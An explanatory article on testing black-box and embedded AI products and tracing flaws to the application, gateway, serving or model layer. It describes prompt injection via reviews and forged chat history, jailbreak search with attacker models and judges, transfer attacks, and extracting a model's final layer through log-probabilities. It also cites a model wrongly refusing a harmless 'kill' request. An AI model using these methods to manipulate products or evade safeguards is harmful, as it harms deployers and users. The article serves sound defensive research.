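# Finding flaws in black-box and embedded AI systems and tracing them to the responsible layer

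## What can an outside researcher see of an AI product?

Few companies that sell an AI product make all of it. A shop with a chat assistant on its website usually rents a language model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and buys or writes the software that connects the model to its product pages and order records. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a reply one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. The company that supplies the model is the provider, and the company that builds it into a product, here the shop, is the deployer.

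Security researchers who work for neither company also test such products. Most of them have black-box access: they can send inputs and see outputs, but they cannot see the code, the logs or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). They use this access to try to find flaws and work out which layer, or part, of the product each flaw comes from. This second task is called layer attribution. Elsewhere in computer security, "attribution" means identifying an attacker, but the flaws studied here often involve no attacker.

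A layer is one separable part of the product:

| Layer | What it consists of | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The product code around the model, including its permissions, its display of answers and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) | The deployer, or a vendor that sells to the deployer |
| Tools and data | Functions that the model can ask for, and the documents and records that feed it | The deployer and outside services; sometimes the public |
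| Gateway | An intermediary that passes many customers' requests on to model providers | The gateway company |
| Serving layer | The software and hardware that run a model and answer requests, including caches, routers and input processing | The provider or a cloud company |
| Model | The trained network itself | The provider |

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, treat the whole stack as one system because how dangerous an output is depends on what surrounds the model. Text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can do damage when the model has permission to write to a database.

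### One request, from the browser and back

Suppose a visitor asks the shop's assistant whether a jacket is waterproof and when an earlier order will arrive. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made website add-ons of the kind that would handle such questions. The plugins appeared on 10,417 sites in a web crawl from August 2024.

The question starts in the browser, which the visitor controls. Anyone can use the browser's developer tools to read what the browser sends and receives, and to change a message before it leaves. A researcher can identify the plugin from markers in the page's code and can also see where the message goes. Seven of the plugins work only with WordPress, a common program for running websites. For these, the browser contacts the shop's own server, which calls the provider through an account that the shop pays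 for. For the ten commercial plugins, the message goes to the plugin's vendor, which manages access to the model.

Eight of the 17 plugins send some or all of the earlier conversation with every new message, and nothing on the receiving end checks it. A visitor can therefore change the record of what the assistant said. In seven of the eight, the visitor can also add a message with the same authority as the shop's own instructions. The vendor of the most widely used plugin fixed this after Kaya and colleagues reported it.

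The application then assembles what the model will read: the system prompt, the conversation, and passages from the shop's documents that seem to match the question. The visitor sees none of this directly, but may have written some of it. Fifteen plugins can collect text from the shop's web pages automatically, without separating the shop's own descriptions from customers' reviews. To find out how often reviews reach the model, the researchers randomly picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Thirty-six of them displayed reviews or comments on their product pages. When the researchers asked those 36 assistants about particular complaints, 13 answered with details from the reviews, so the answers alone revealed part of the model's hidden input. The shop's staff may see no more than the visitor does, because all but two of the affected plugins show them only the visitor's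 messages and the replies, not the retrieved passages.

An AI product can reveal more when it fails than when it answers. In a spot check of 200 sites, Kaya and colleagues found 37 visible assistants that did not work. In 13 cases the error was an exhausted OpenAI quota, which shows an outsider that OpenAI is the provider and that the shop holds the account.

An application may reach the provider through a gateway, such as OpenRouter. The gateway ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so every prompt, reply and tool input is readable inside it (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026). The customer cannot tell from outside whether the reply is the provider's own. The gateway also selects the provider, the model and any fallback for each request (*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, 2026). It could substitute a cheaper model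 or silently drop part of a long conversation, two of the behaviours listed in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026).

Some switching is routine, and the gateway documents it. When customers use their own provider accounts and their keys fail or reach a limit, OpenRouter by default sends the request through its shared accounts, according to its *BYOK* page. The customer can look up the status code that each provider returned. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes a suffix on the model's name that sorts the available hosts by price. The shop can see all this if it holds the account. Its visitors may see no sign of a gateway except some variation in response times.

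The serving layer runs the model, and several companies may each operate one for the same model. Anthropic offers its Claude models through its own API (an interface for programs), Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, using three families of chips, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A visitor to the shop can time the reply but learn little else about this layer. A researcher with an account at the provider can also see the data returned with each reply. For OpenAI's API, the reference page *Chat* lists the model's name, the reason the reply stopped (such as a content filter), token counts, and optional log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model rated each token and the most likely alternatives. It also lists a code for the backend configuration, which can help researchers notice changes in the serving layer, but OpenAI has marked this field as deprecated.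 A shop that calls the API directly receives the same fields, but its developers may pass only the text on to visitors.

An outsider sees only the model's effect on that text, though researchers can sometimes identify a hidden model from its characteristic responses, a technique called fingerprinting.

The model cannot look up the order itself. It produces a tool call, which is a structured request with a function's name and arguments. The application's code then runs the function or rejects the call. OpenAI advises developers to check the arguments first, since the model may invent parameters. A wrong action can therefore start in the model even though the application should have stopped it. An outsider does not normally see the call but can see its effects, such as an order status, a new calendar booking or an unexpected email.

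The researcher can again inspect everything that reaches the browser when the answer comes back. If the page displays a reply without cleaning it, the browser may run text in the reply as code. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) records such a case in Lenovo's customer service assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-4. Attackers could manipulate the model and use cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code in someone else's browser, to steal the cookies that keep a user logged in. Lenovo, the deployer, patched the flaw. CX Today's *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* describes a similar case, in which Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found four flaws in the train company's assistant. The servers did not consistently enforce controls that were present in the interface.

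### Degrees of access

The shop's visitor has black-box access to the whole product. A researcher with an API account has black-box access to only the model and its serving layer, and writes the system prompt themselves. Both are outsiders, but the visitor has to consider many more possible causes of a strange answer.

Partial access takes several forms, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe the benefits of two of them in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Log-probabilities let a researcher estimate directly how a model's answers are distributed, whereas a black-box tester has to draw many samples. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the researcher supplies, can bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts miss.

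Researchers can install a downloadable client and examine the application itself. Kaya and colleagues set up every plugin on their own test site. For the WordPress plugins, they supplied their own OpenAI account, so they could read the request logs and see how each plugin labelled the text it retrieved. They could not see those logs for nearly all the commercial plugins, so they had to question the chatbot about its own input, repeat this for five products and take the majority answer.

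Full access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer) and the gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would change its output. Normally only the provider has all of this. Outside access to the leading models is often black-box only and depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

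Charnock and colleagues doubt that queries alone can reveal very much. Sampling cannot efficiently cover all possible inputs, and the results depend on the tester's prompting technique. If a tester can use only the public product, its safeguards can also hide what the model is able to do, and rate limits may leave too few answers for statistical analysis.

The usual labels for these levels of access (black-box, grey-box and white-box) are not used consistently. Charnock and colleagues classify log-probabilities as grey-box access, although OpenAI's documentation for its ordinary API includes them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for the deployer's access, which includes logs, the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool records, but not weights. Log-probabilities and a deployer's logs give a tester quite different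 information, so it is more useful to list what the tester had than to give one of these labels.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

"Flaw" is the broadest term for what researchers look for. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting system, defines flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An assistant that should discuss only jackets but writes computer code for anyone who asks has a flaw. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security guarantee, such as one that lets a visitor read another customer's address. People disagree about whether a model's unwanted behaviour can itself count as a vulnerability. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation, such as a visitor actually reading another customer's address.

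Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A visitor can type it into the chat. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, page or message, such as a customer review containing a line that tells the assistant to recommend another shop. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its provider forbids, such as instructions for a weapon presented as a story.

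Kaya and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaks by the parties involved. In a jailbreak, a user acts against the provider. Prompt injection involves the provider, the application's developer and an untrusted third party. The injected instruction can look harmless because the damage depends on the application. Natanzi and Tang allow more overlap, treating a jailbreak as one possible goal of a prompt injection.

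### Why the layer matters

Suppose the assistant promises 60 days for returns when the shop allows 30. A visitor's screenshot would look the same under each of three possible causes. The model may have ignored a correct policy page in its input, and the provider might then need to retrain it. The shop may have left an outdated page among the assistant's documents, which its own staff can fix by changing the configuration. Or the plugin may have a bug that cuts off long pages, which the plugin's vendor has to patch.

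In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic investigated and reported three bugs in the serving layer. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, it misrouted 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so the quality of the model's answers depended partly on which company hosted it.

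Users complained again in the spring of 2026. This time, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API was unaffected and the problems came from the application layer of the programming assistant Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies. That line was associated with a 3% drop on one of the company's evaluations. Engineers restored the setting, patched the bug and removed the line. None of the repairs in either year involved retraining a model. Although Anthropic controlled nearly every layer involved, it needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug that discarded reasoning.

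In a product like the shop's assistant, several companies each hold part of the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a fictional case in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider can link the behaviour with high confidence to tampered training examples. The firm can show from its logs that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, which supports a medium-confidence finding. An outside regulator can show that the assistant misbehaves systematically, but cannot tell whether the fault is in the model or its input.

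The exact text the model read is usually gone once the request ends unless somebody logged it, and the provider may update the model before anyone investigates. The weights and training data last much longer, but they stay with the provider. Outsiders can fill part of this gap by keeping their own notes. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that, to repair a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and the access channel, meaning a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the reporting systems Longpre and colleagues surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

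## How does this differ from testing conventional software?

To debug an ordinary program, developers compare its behaviour with what it should do, reproduce the failure, narrow down the input that triggers it, repair the faulty code, and rerun the input to check the repair. A language model complicates each of these steps, and a tester with black-box access also cannot read the code. Much of an AI product is still conventional software, though, and the usual methods work on those parts.

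### Deciding what counts as a failure

Almost every program has to meet some unwritten requirements, such as not crashing and not mixing up its users' records. If an online shop's order page shows a visitor someone else's address, nobody needs a specification to call it a failure. Developers write down other requirements, and can turn a rule like "returns are accepted within 30 days" into an automatic test.

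A model's provider expects it to make some mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) compares this to a spam filter. A report that one unwanted email got through is of little use to the vendor, but a report of an easy way to get any email through is worth acting on. Some errors are unacceptable even once. For the rest, a tester has to show that the errors together amount to a problem, and the vendor can reply that the system is performing within its normal limits, which an outsider may be unable to check. Cattell and colleagues want vendors to document what each model is for and what it should not do, so that testers have a standard to test against.

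A model also fails when it refuses harmless requests. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which just means stopping a program.

Testers of conventional software can often automate the search for failures. In fuzzing, a program randomly changes an input, runs the software on it and checks for a crash or a hang. It keeps the inputs that cause errors or other interesting behaviour and mutates them again. Miller and colleagues proposed the technique in 1988, according to *Fuzzing Frameworks for Server-side Web Applications* (2024). Most traditional fuzzers are black-box tools, according to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), so fuzzing does not require access to the code. Grey-box fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, which helps them reach untested parts.

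An outsider testing an AI product has no such record, but a bigger problem is that the product doesn't crash when it gives a dangerous answer. The answer comes in the same form as a good one, so the tester needs another way to recognise it, which software testers call an oracle. Zhou and colleagues used a small second model to decide whether each reply was a refusal, and checked its decisions against those of human reviewers.

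An unreliable oracle can make a fuzzer look much better than it is. ORFuzz, which mutates prompts in search of unjustified refusals, reported near-perfect results. Zhou and colleagues, who built a competing tool, found that nearly all of ORFuzz's prompts wrapped a malicious sentence in a harmless task. Almost half asked the model to repeat the sentence. A model could reasonably refuse such requests, so many of these refusals may not have been failures.

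Judging the result is easier when the model can act. If an injected instruction tells the shop's assistant to cancel an order, the tester can look up the order to see whether it was cancelled.

### Reproducing a failure that comes and goes

A conventional program that fails once will usually fail again when given the same input in the same state, unless the bug depends on timing. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, so a prompt that produced one bad answer may produce fifty good ones afterward.

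Suppose the assistant reveals another customer's order with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of *n* tries in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs to bring this down to 5%, which takes *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) tries:

| Failure rate per try | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
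|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 300 tries produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tries gives a good approximation of this upper limit. For an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 failures a day.

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of failing, which is reasonable for one prompt but not for a mixture of prompts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for prompt injection attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, while it was writing code. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success,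 the rate for a hundred attempts would have been about 99%. Presumably some of the targets failed within a few attempts while others hardly ever failed.

The failure rate can also change when the provider changes the model. Users of a hosted model often cannot see which version they are using, and nobody outside the provider can reproduce a problem once the provider has fixed it, as Cattell and colleagues note. With downloadable software, a tester can usually reinstall the old version.

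Suppose a researcher sees three failures in 150 tries on Monday and none in 150 on Friday. The provider may have fixed the flaw, replaced the model, or changed nothing. If the failure rate stayed the same, three failures in 300 tries would all fall on Monday about one time in eight. Two tries a minute apart may also reach different systems. Anthropic's bugs in 2025, for example, affected only requests sent to certain servers. Researchers are more likely to notice a change if they also repeat unrelated prompts whose usual answers they know.

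### Finding the cause

A failing input often contains a lot that has nothing to do with the failure, and delta debugging removes it automatically. According to *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), its first use was on bug reports for the Mozilla browser, many of which included long web pages. The algorithm splits the input in two and tests each half. If one half still causes the failure, the algorithm discards the other and starts again. If neither does, it cuts the input into smaller pieces and tries leaving out one at a time. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear.

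This method needs no access to source code, only a yes or no after each test, so it also works through an API. Zhou and colleagues used it on prompts that models refused. They removed whole sentences before single words, because random deletions tend to leave nonsense. In the Python example, only the word "kill" remained, and the model answered the original question once "terminate" replaced it. Across two sets of harmless prompts, rewriting only the fragments the method found reduced refusals by 69% on average.

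Random outputs make each yes-or-no result less reliable. Zhou and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero while they searched. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, reran each successful reduction and marked it unresolved if the result changed. These precautions suit behaviour that happens nearly every time. For a flaw that appears 2% of the time, a tester would need 149 tries at every step and would still miss it in 5% of the steps where it was present. Over 20 such steps, the chance of at least one miss is 64%. Setting the temperature to zero might hide a rare flaw completely, and a visitor to the shop cannot change the temperature.

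The shortest input that still fails may not show why the original input failed. One prompt can contain several triggers, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a shortened prompt may be refused for a different reason from the original. How much can be removed also depends on the model. When Alfageeh and colleagues shortened the worked examples in a prompt while requiring the same answers, they could remove 38% of the text in one run and 87% in another with a different model.

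A developer with the code can run the shortened input in a debugger and follow it to the faulty line. The outsider has only the word "kill" and can't tell whether the model or a separate filter rejected it. To find out, researchers have to compare the layers under controlled conditions, and even that may not give an answer. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues observe in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that a flaw in an AI system can come from bad training data, reused weights or ordinary code, and that proving which one was responsible may be impossible.

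Taint tracking follows untrusted data forwards through a program. A tool marks the data where it enters and carries the mark along whenever the program copies the data or computes something from it. The tool raises an alarm if marked data reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command, without passing a check. It needs the code or a way to observe the running program.

The shop's developers can still do this in their own code, but they can't follow the text through the model, which writes new text instead of copying the old. In an example from *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), a confidential note about a bug in "Project Titan" becomes "Improved login security" after two rewrites. A search for the project's name would find nothing. Developers could mark everything the model writes after it has read untrusted text, but then nearly all the output of an assistant that regularly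 reads customer reviews would be marked.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Wen, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tool that traces flows from untrusted sources to sensitive operations. It looks for shared meaning, influence on the model's decisions, and information that returns from memory in a later session. On 400 test scenarios, it detected these flows substantially better than FIDES, an existing system. NeuroTaint works from records of what the agent did, which a deployer may have but a visitor does not. Visitors can run a cruder check by hand, as Kaya and colleagues did when they asked shops' AI assistants about complaints in customer reviews.

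### Checking a fix

For a conventional bug that fails every time, one run on the repaired version may be enough to confirm the fix, and developers keep the input as a test for future versions. This approach still works if the fault lies in the code around a model. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, tested patches for vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only through a model. They replayed fixed attack text to avoid random results. They also wrote variants of each attack and kept only those that worked on the old version and failed on the repaired one.

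If the provider has changed the model itself, the tester has to measure the failure rate again. Suppose the provider says that a failure rate of 2% is now below 0.2%. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes 1,497 tries without a failure, all on the same version. Other wordings need separate tests, because the provider may have blocked only the prompt in the report.

Published defences against prompt injection have run into this problem. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve such defences, most of which had blocked almost all attacks in their original tests. Those tests used fixed sets of attacks. When Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks for each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

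### SQL injection and prompt injection

The best-known comparison between old and new flaws concerns SQL, a language for querying databases. Suppose the shop's order page builds a query by pasting in whatever the customer types. A customer who types SQL instead of an order number can change the query and read or delete other people's orders.

Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The application sends the database a query with a blank in it, and the database works out the query's structure before the customer's text goes into the blank. The database then treats the text as a value and never as a command, whatever it contains. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" in 2022 and drew the parallel with SQL injection. Willison (2025) stresses that parameterised queries give complete protection when used correctly, whereas a remedy that worked 99%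 of the time would leave no database safe.

A prompt has no such blank, because the system prompt, the customer's question and the retrieved reviews reach the model as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C warns against comparing the two attacks. Developers can label untrusted text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work, because the model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

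David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a trusted component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and therefore advises limiting the damage with ordinary code outside the model. For instance, an assistant reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the stranger could do.

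Later authors disagree about how closely prompt injection resembles SQL injection. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) repeats the NCSC's warning, while *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats prompt injection as the latest form of an old flaw, in which a system treats data as instructions. Narisetty and colleagues also group the two together, but explain that the remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection because SQL has a grammar that lets a database separate commands from values, and ordinary language does not. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) also describes prompt injection as harder to fix than SQL injection, but proposes handling it as a data-flow problem, with a rule that unchecked database content must not enter the prompt.

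Much of this disagreement is about classification. None of these sources offers an equivalent of the parameterised query for prompts, and several recommend controls outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such control, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. It reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it did no better. That is encouraging, but the test used one small model and a single attack template, and a 4.2% success rate is still far from the complete protection that Willison describes.

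The NCSC's later guidance relies heavily on conventional security. In May 2026, it co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from four other countries. *Careful adoption* calls AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and tells organisations to protect them within their existing security frameworks. In August, the NCSC urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for AI agents, according to Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

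### Are most AI flaws familiar software problems?

Public records suggest that many security flaws in AI systems are conventional software flaws. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 security advisories that mentioned language-model components and found no new kind of coding weakness. The most common weaknesses were long-standing ones, such as letting an attacker insert code or commands. Of 2,888 vulnerabilities in open-source AI components, Ma and colleagues judged that only 116 were related to language models, and that an attacker needed the model to exploit just 41 of those. In 20 of the 41, the application ran code or expressions that the model had generated.

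Conventional security fixes can help even when the attack depends on the model. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes chatbots that turn a user's request into SQL and run it with access to every table. An attacker can ask for other people's data in plain English. A parameterised query would not help if the model writes the whole command, but a shop could give its assistant a database account that can read only the current customer's orders.

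These counts probably understate the problems that come from models. The databases behind them list software packages and version numbers, and a model that customers can reach only through an API may have neither. Cattell and colleagues note that hosted services rarely receive a CVE, a public identifier for a single vulnerability. The advisories also have no field for the model's role. When Shifat and colleagues read 100 of them closely, they found that 18% involved prompt injection, which the standard weakness categories had not shown.

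Bieringer and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and argue that applying conventional reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". Attacks on AI may succeed on particular queries rather than exploit a single bug that a developer can remove. Companies also keep their models secret, so outsiders struggle to verify a report.

Their argument is about reporting, and much of it draws on attacks against machine learning in general, so it does not show that conventional testing fails on the ordinary code in an AI product. They also propose verifying a flaw in a private model by finding the underlying cause and reproducing it on a public model. For example, if a certain string makes a private model repeat its training data, researchers can try the same kind of string on a public model, and other providers can check their own models. This works only if the researchers have identified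 the cause correctly.

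## How are flaws found in a model that only answers queries?

A researcher with an API account can send a model almost any text, but nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The main search methods differ in how they choose what to try next, what the API has to return, how many queries they use and how they tend to go wrong.

### Searching with people, programs and other models

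Expert testers start from a threat model, which describes who might attack, what that person controls and what they want. The testers turn this into a specific goal with a clear test for success. Then they write an input, read the reply and adjust their next attempt. This method needs only text access and can take few queries, but it uses a lot of skilled people's time. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that attacks have become harder since Gray Swan's first public contest in September 2024. In that contest, contestants broke some open models within minutes, and clever contestants could usually break the better-protected ones within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks now take much more technical skill, and fewer people are able and willing to attempt them.

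Expert testers can easily miss problems they don't think to look for. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) point out in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most tests are in English and that many testers focus on the model and neglect the system around it.

A program can automate part of the work by mutating a few seed inputs, as a fuzzer does. It scores each reply by how close the reply comes to the target failure, and keeps the best variants for the next round. The score guides the search, as code coverage does in grey-box fuzzing. The reply text is enough to compute a score, but log-probabilities allow a finer one, because the tester can see a refusal becoming slightly less likely long before it disappears. Fifty rounds of 20 variants would use 1,000 queries.

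If every reply gets the same score, the scores can't guide the program's search. The program can also find inputs whose harmless replies the scoring rule wrongly counts as failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) calls this "judge-hacking" and notes that merely generating many candidates can produce it. Suppose the rule makes this mistake on 1% of harmless replies. After 500 harmless replies, the chance that it has wrongly counted at least one as a failure is over 99%.

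A second language model can write the test inputs instead. It receives the goal and proposes an input, the target replies, and a judge (often a third model) scores the result. The attacking model reads the reply and the score before it tries again. This method also needs only text access, and it can take few queries, as in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao et al., 2023).

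A low success rate may just mean that the attacking model is weak. OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of its direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, the average was 3.77%. The length of the conversation also matters. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that tests with several turns ranked closed models differently from single-prompt tests.

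### Estimating a gradient from pairs of queries

A tester who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to any part of the input would affect the output. This is called the gradient, and it shows which way to change the input. Without the weights, the tester can estimate the gradient by querying the model with pairs of slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs.

Let *x* be an input made of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and let *f*(*x*) be a score that the tester wants to raise. The tester draws *n* random directions *u*ᵢ, with each component drawn from a standard normal distribution, and moves a small distance *μ* both ways along each:

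*g* ≈ (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*f*(*x* + *μu*ᵢ) − *f*(*x* − *μu*ᵢ)] / (2*μ*) · *u*ᵢ

If *μ* is 0.01 and the two scores are 0.34 and 0.30, the slope in that direction is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2. The estimate *g* is the average of the directions, each multiplied by its slope. The tester moves *x* a little along *g* and repeats the process.

Each estimate takes 2*n* queries, and the API must return a numerical score. Checking every value in a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels separately would take 301,056 queries, so testers use far fewer random directions and accept a rougher estimate. Noise is the usual problem. In the example above, an error of 0.01 in one score would shift the slope by 0.5.

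This kind of estimate is harder for text, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.01. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, consider it intractable for production language models for that reason. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found a partial workaround. They replaced words with others of similar meaning, converted the texts into lists of numbers, and used regression to estimate how changes in the input affect the output. The method needs only text replies, but they designed it to recognise copied models and did not use it to search for flaws.

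### Attacks that transfer from another model

Testers can also get gradients from a different model. They download the weights of an open model, use its gradients to construct an input that makes it fail, and send that input to the closed target. This requires only text access to the target and may take as little as one query per candidate input. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from open models this way.

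An attack developed on one model often fails on the target. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. But none of the attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

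People wrote these attacks, so the result is not direct evidence about attacks built from gradients. Randomness also played a part, since many attacks that had broken a model failed when the researchers reran them on it. Still, the result suggests that the best models for developing attacks are the most robust ones. In this competition those were closed models, whose gradients outsiders cannot see.

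### Extracting part of a model

Queries can sometimes reveal exact facts about a model's internals. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues worked out the width of several OpenAI models and recovered the whole final layer of two of them.

Before choosing each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the hidden width. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix *W* to score every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while hidden widths are typically in the thousands.

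The model therefore computes each list of scores, which may have 100,000 entries, from only *h* numbers. If *H* holds the hidden numbers for many prompts, the matrix of all their scores is *Q* = *WH*. The rank of *Q* is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a combination of the others. It cannot exceed *h*, and it normally reaches *h* once there are enough varied prompts.

Here are the scores from an imaginary model with four tokens in its vocabulary:

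| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Prompt 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The third row is twice the first plus the second. If every further prompt also gives a combination of the first two rows, the rank is 2, and the outsider has learned, without seeing any weights, that the model's hidden width is also 2.

With real models, rounding errors hide these exact relationships. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, it came at 757, and they discovered that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

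No production API they knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and also let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that was already the most likely. If *y* is a returned log-probability and *z* an original score, the difference between a chosen token *i* and the top token *R* is:

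*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*

The attacker fills in the matrix by repeating this for other tokens and prompts. Finding the width requires scores for only slightly more than *h* tokens. With scores for the whole vocabulary, the same calculation also recovers *W*, except for an unknown transformation that mixes its columns.

OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct:

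| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

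OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several ways to do this, such as adding noise to the scores or refusing requests that use both biases and log-probabilities. Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not be enough, because an attacker who could still set biases could work out the scores by seeing which token the model chose, using 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25.

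The providers could fix this flaw by changing the API, without retraining a model, even though the flaw leaked information about the model. The attack recovers only one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the others.

### The red-teaming competitions

Red teaming means testing a defence by playing the attacker. Gray Swan runs public red-teaming competitions in which people attack unnamed models for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the competition held in March and April 2025, which the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored. Contestants tried to make AI agents (models that can use tools) break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as by disclosing another patient's medical records.

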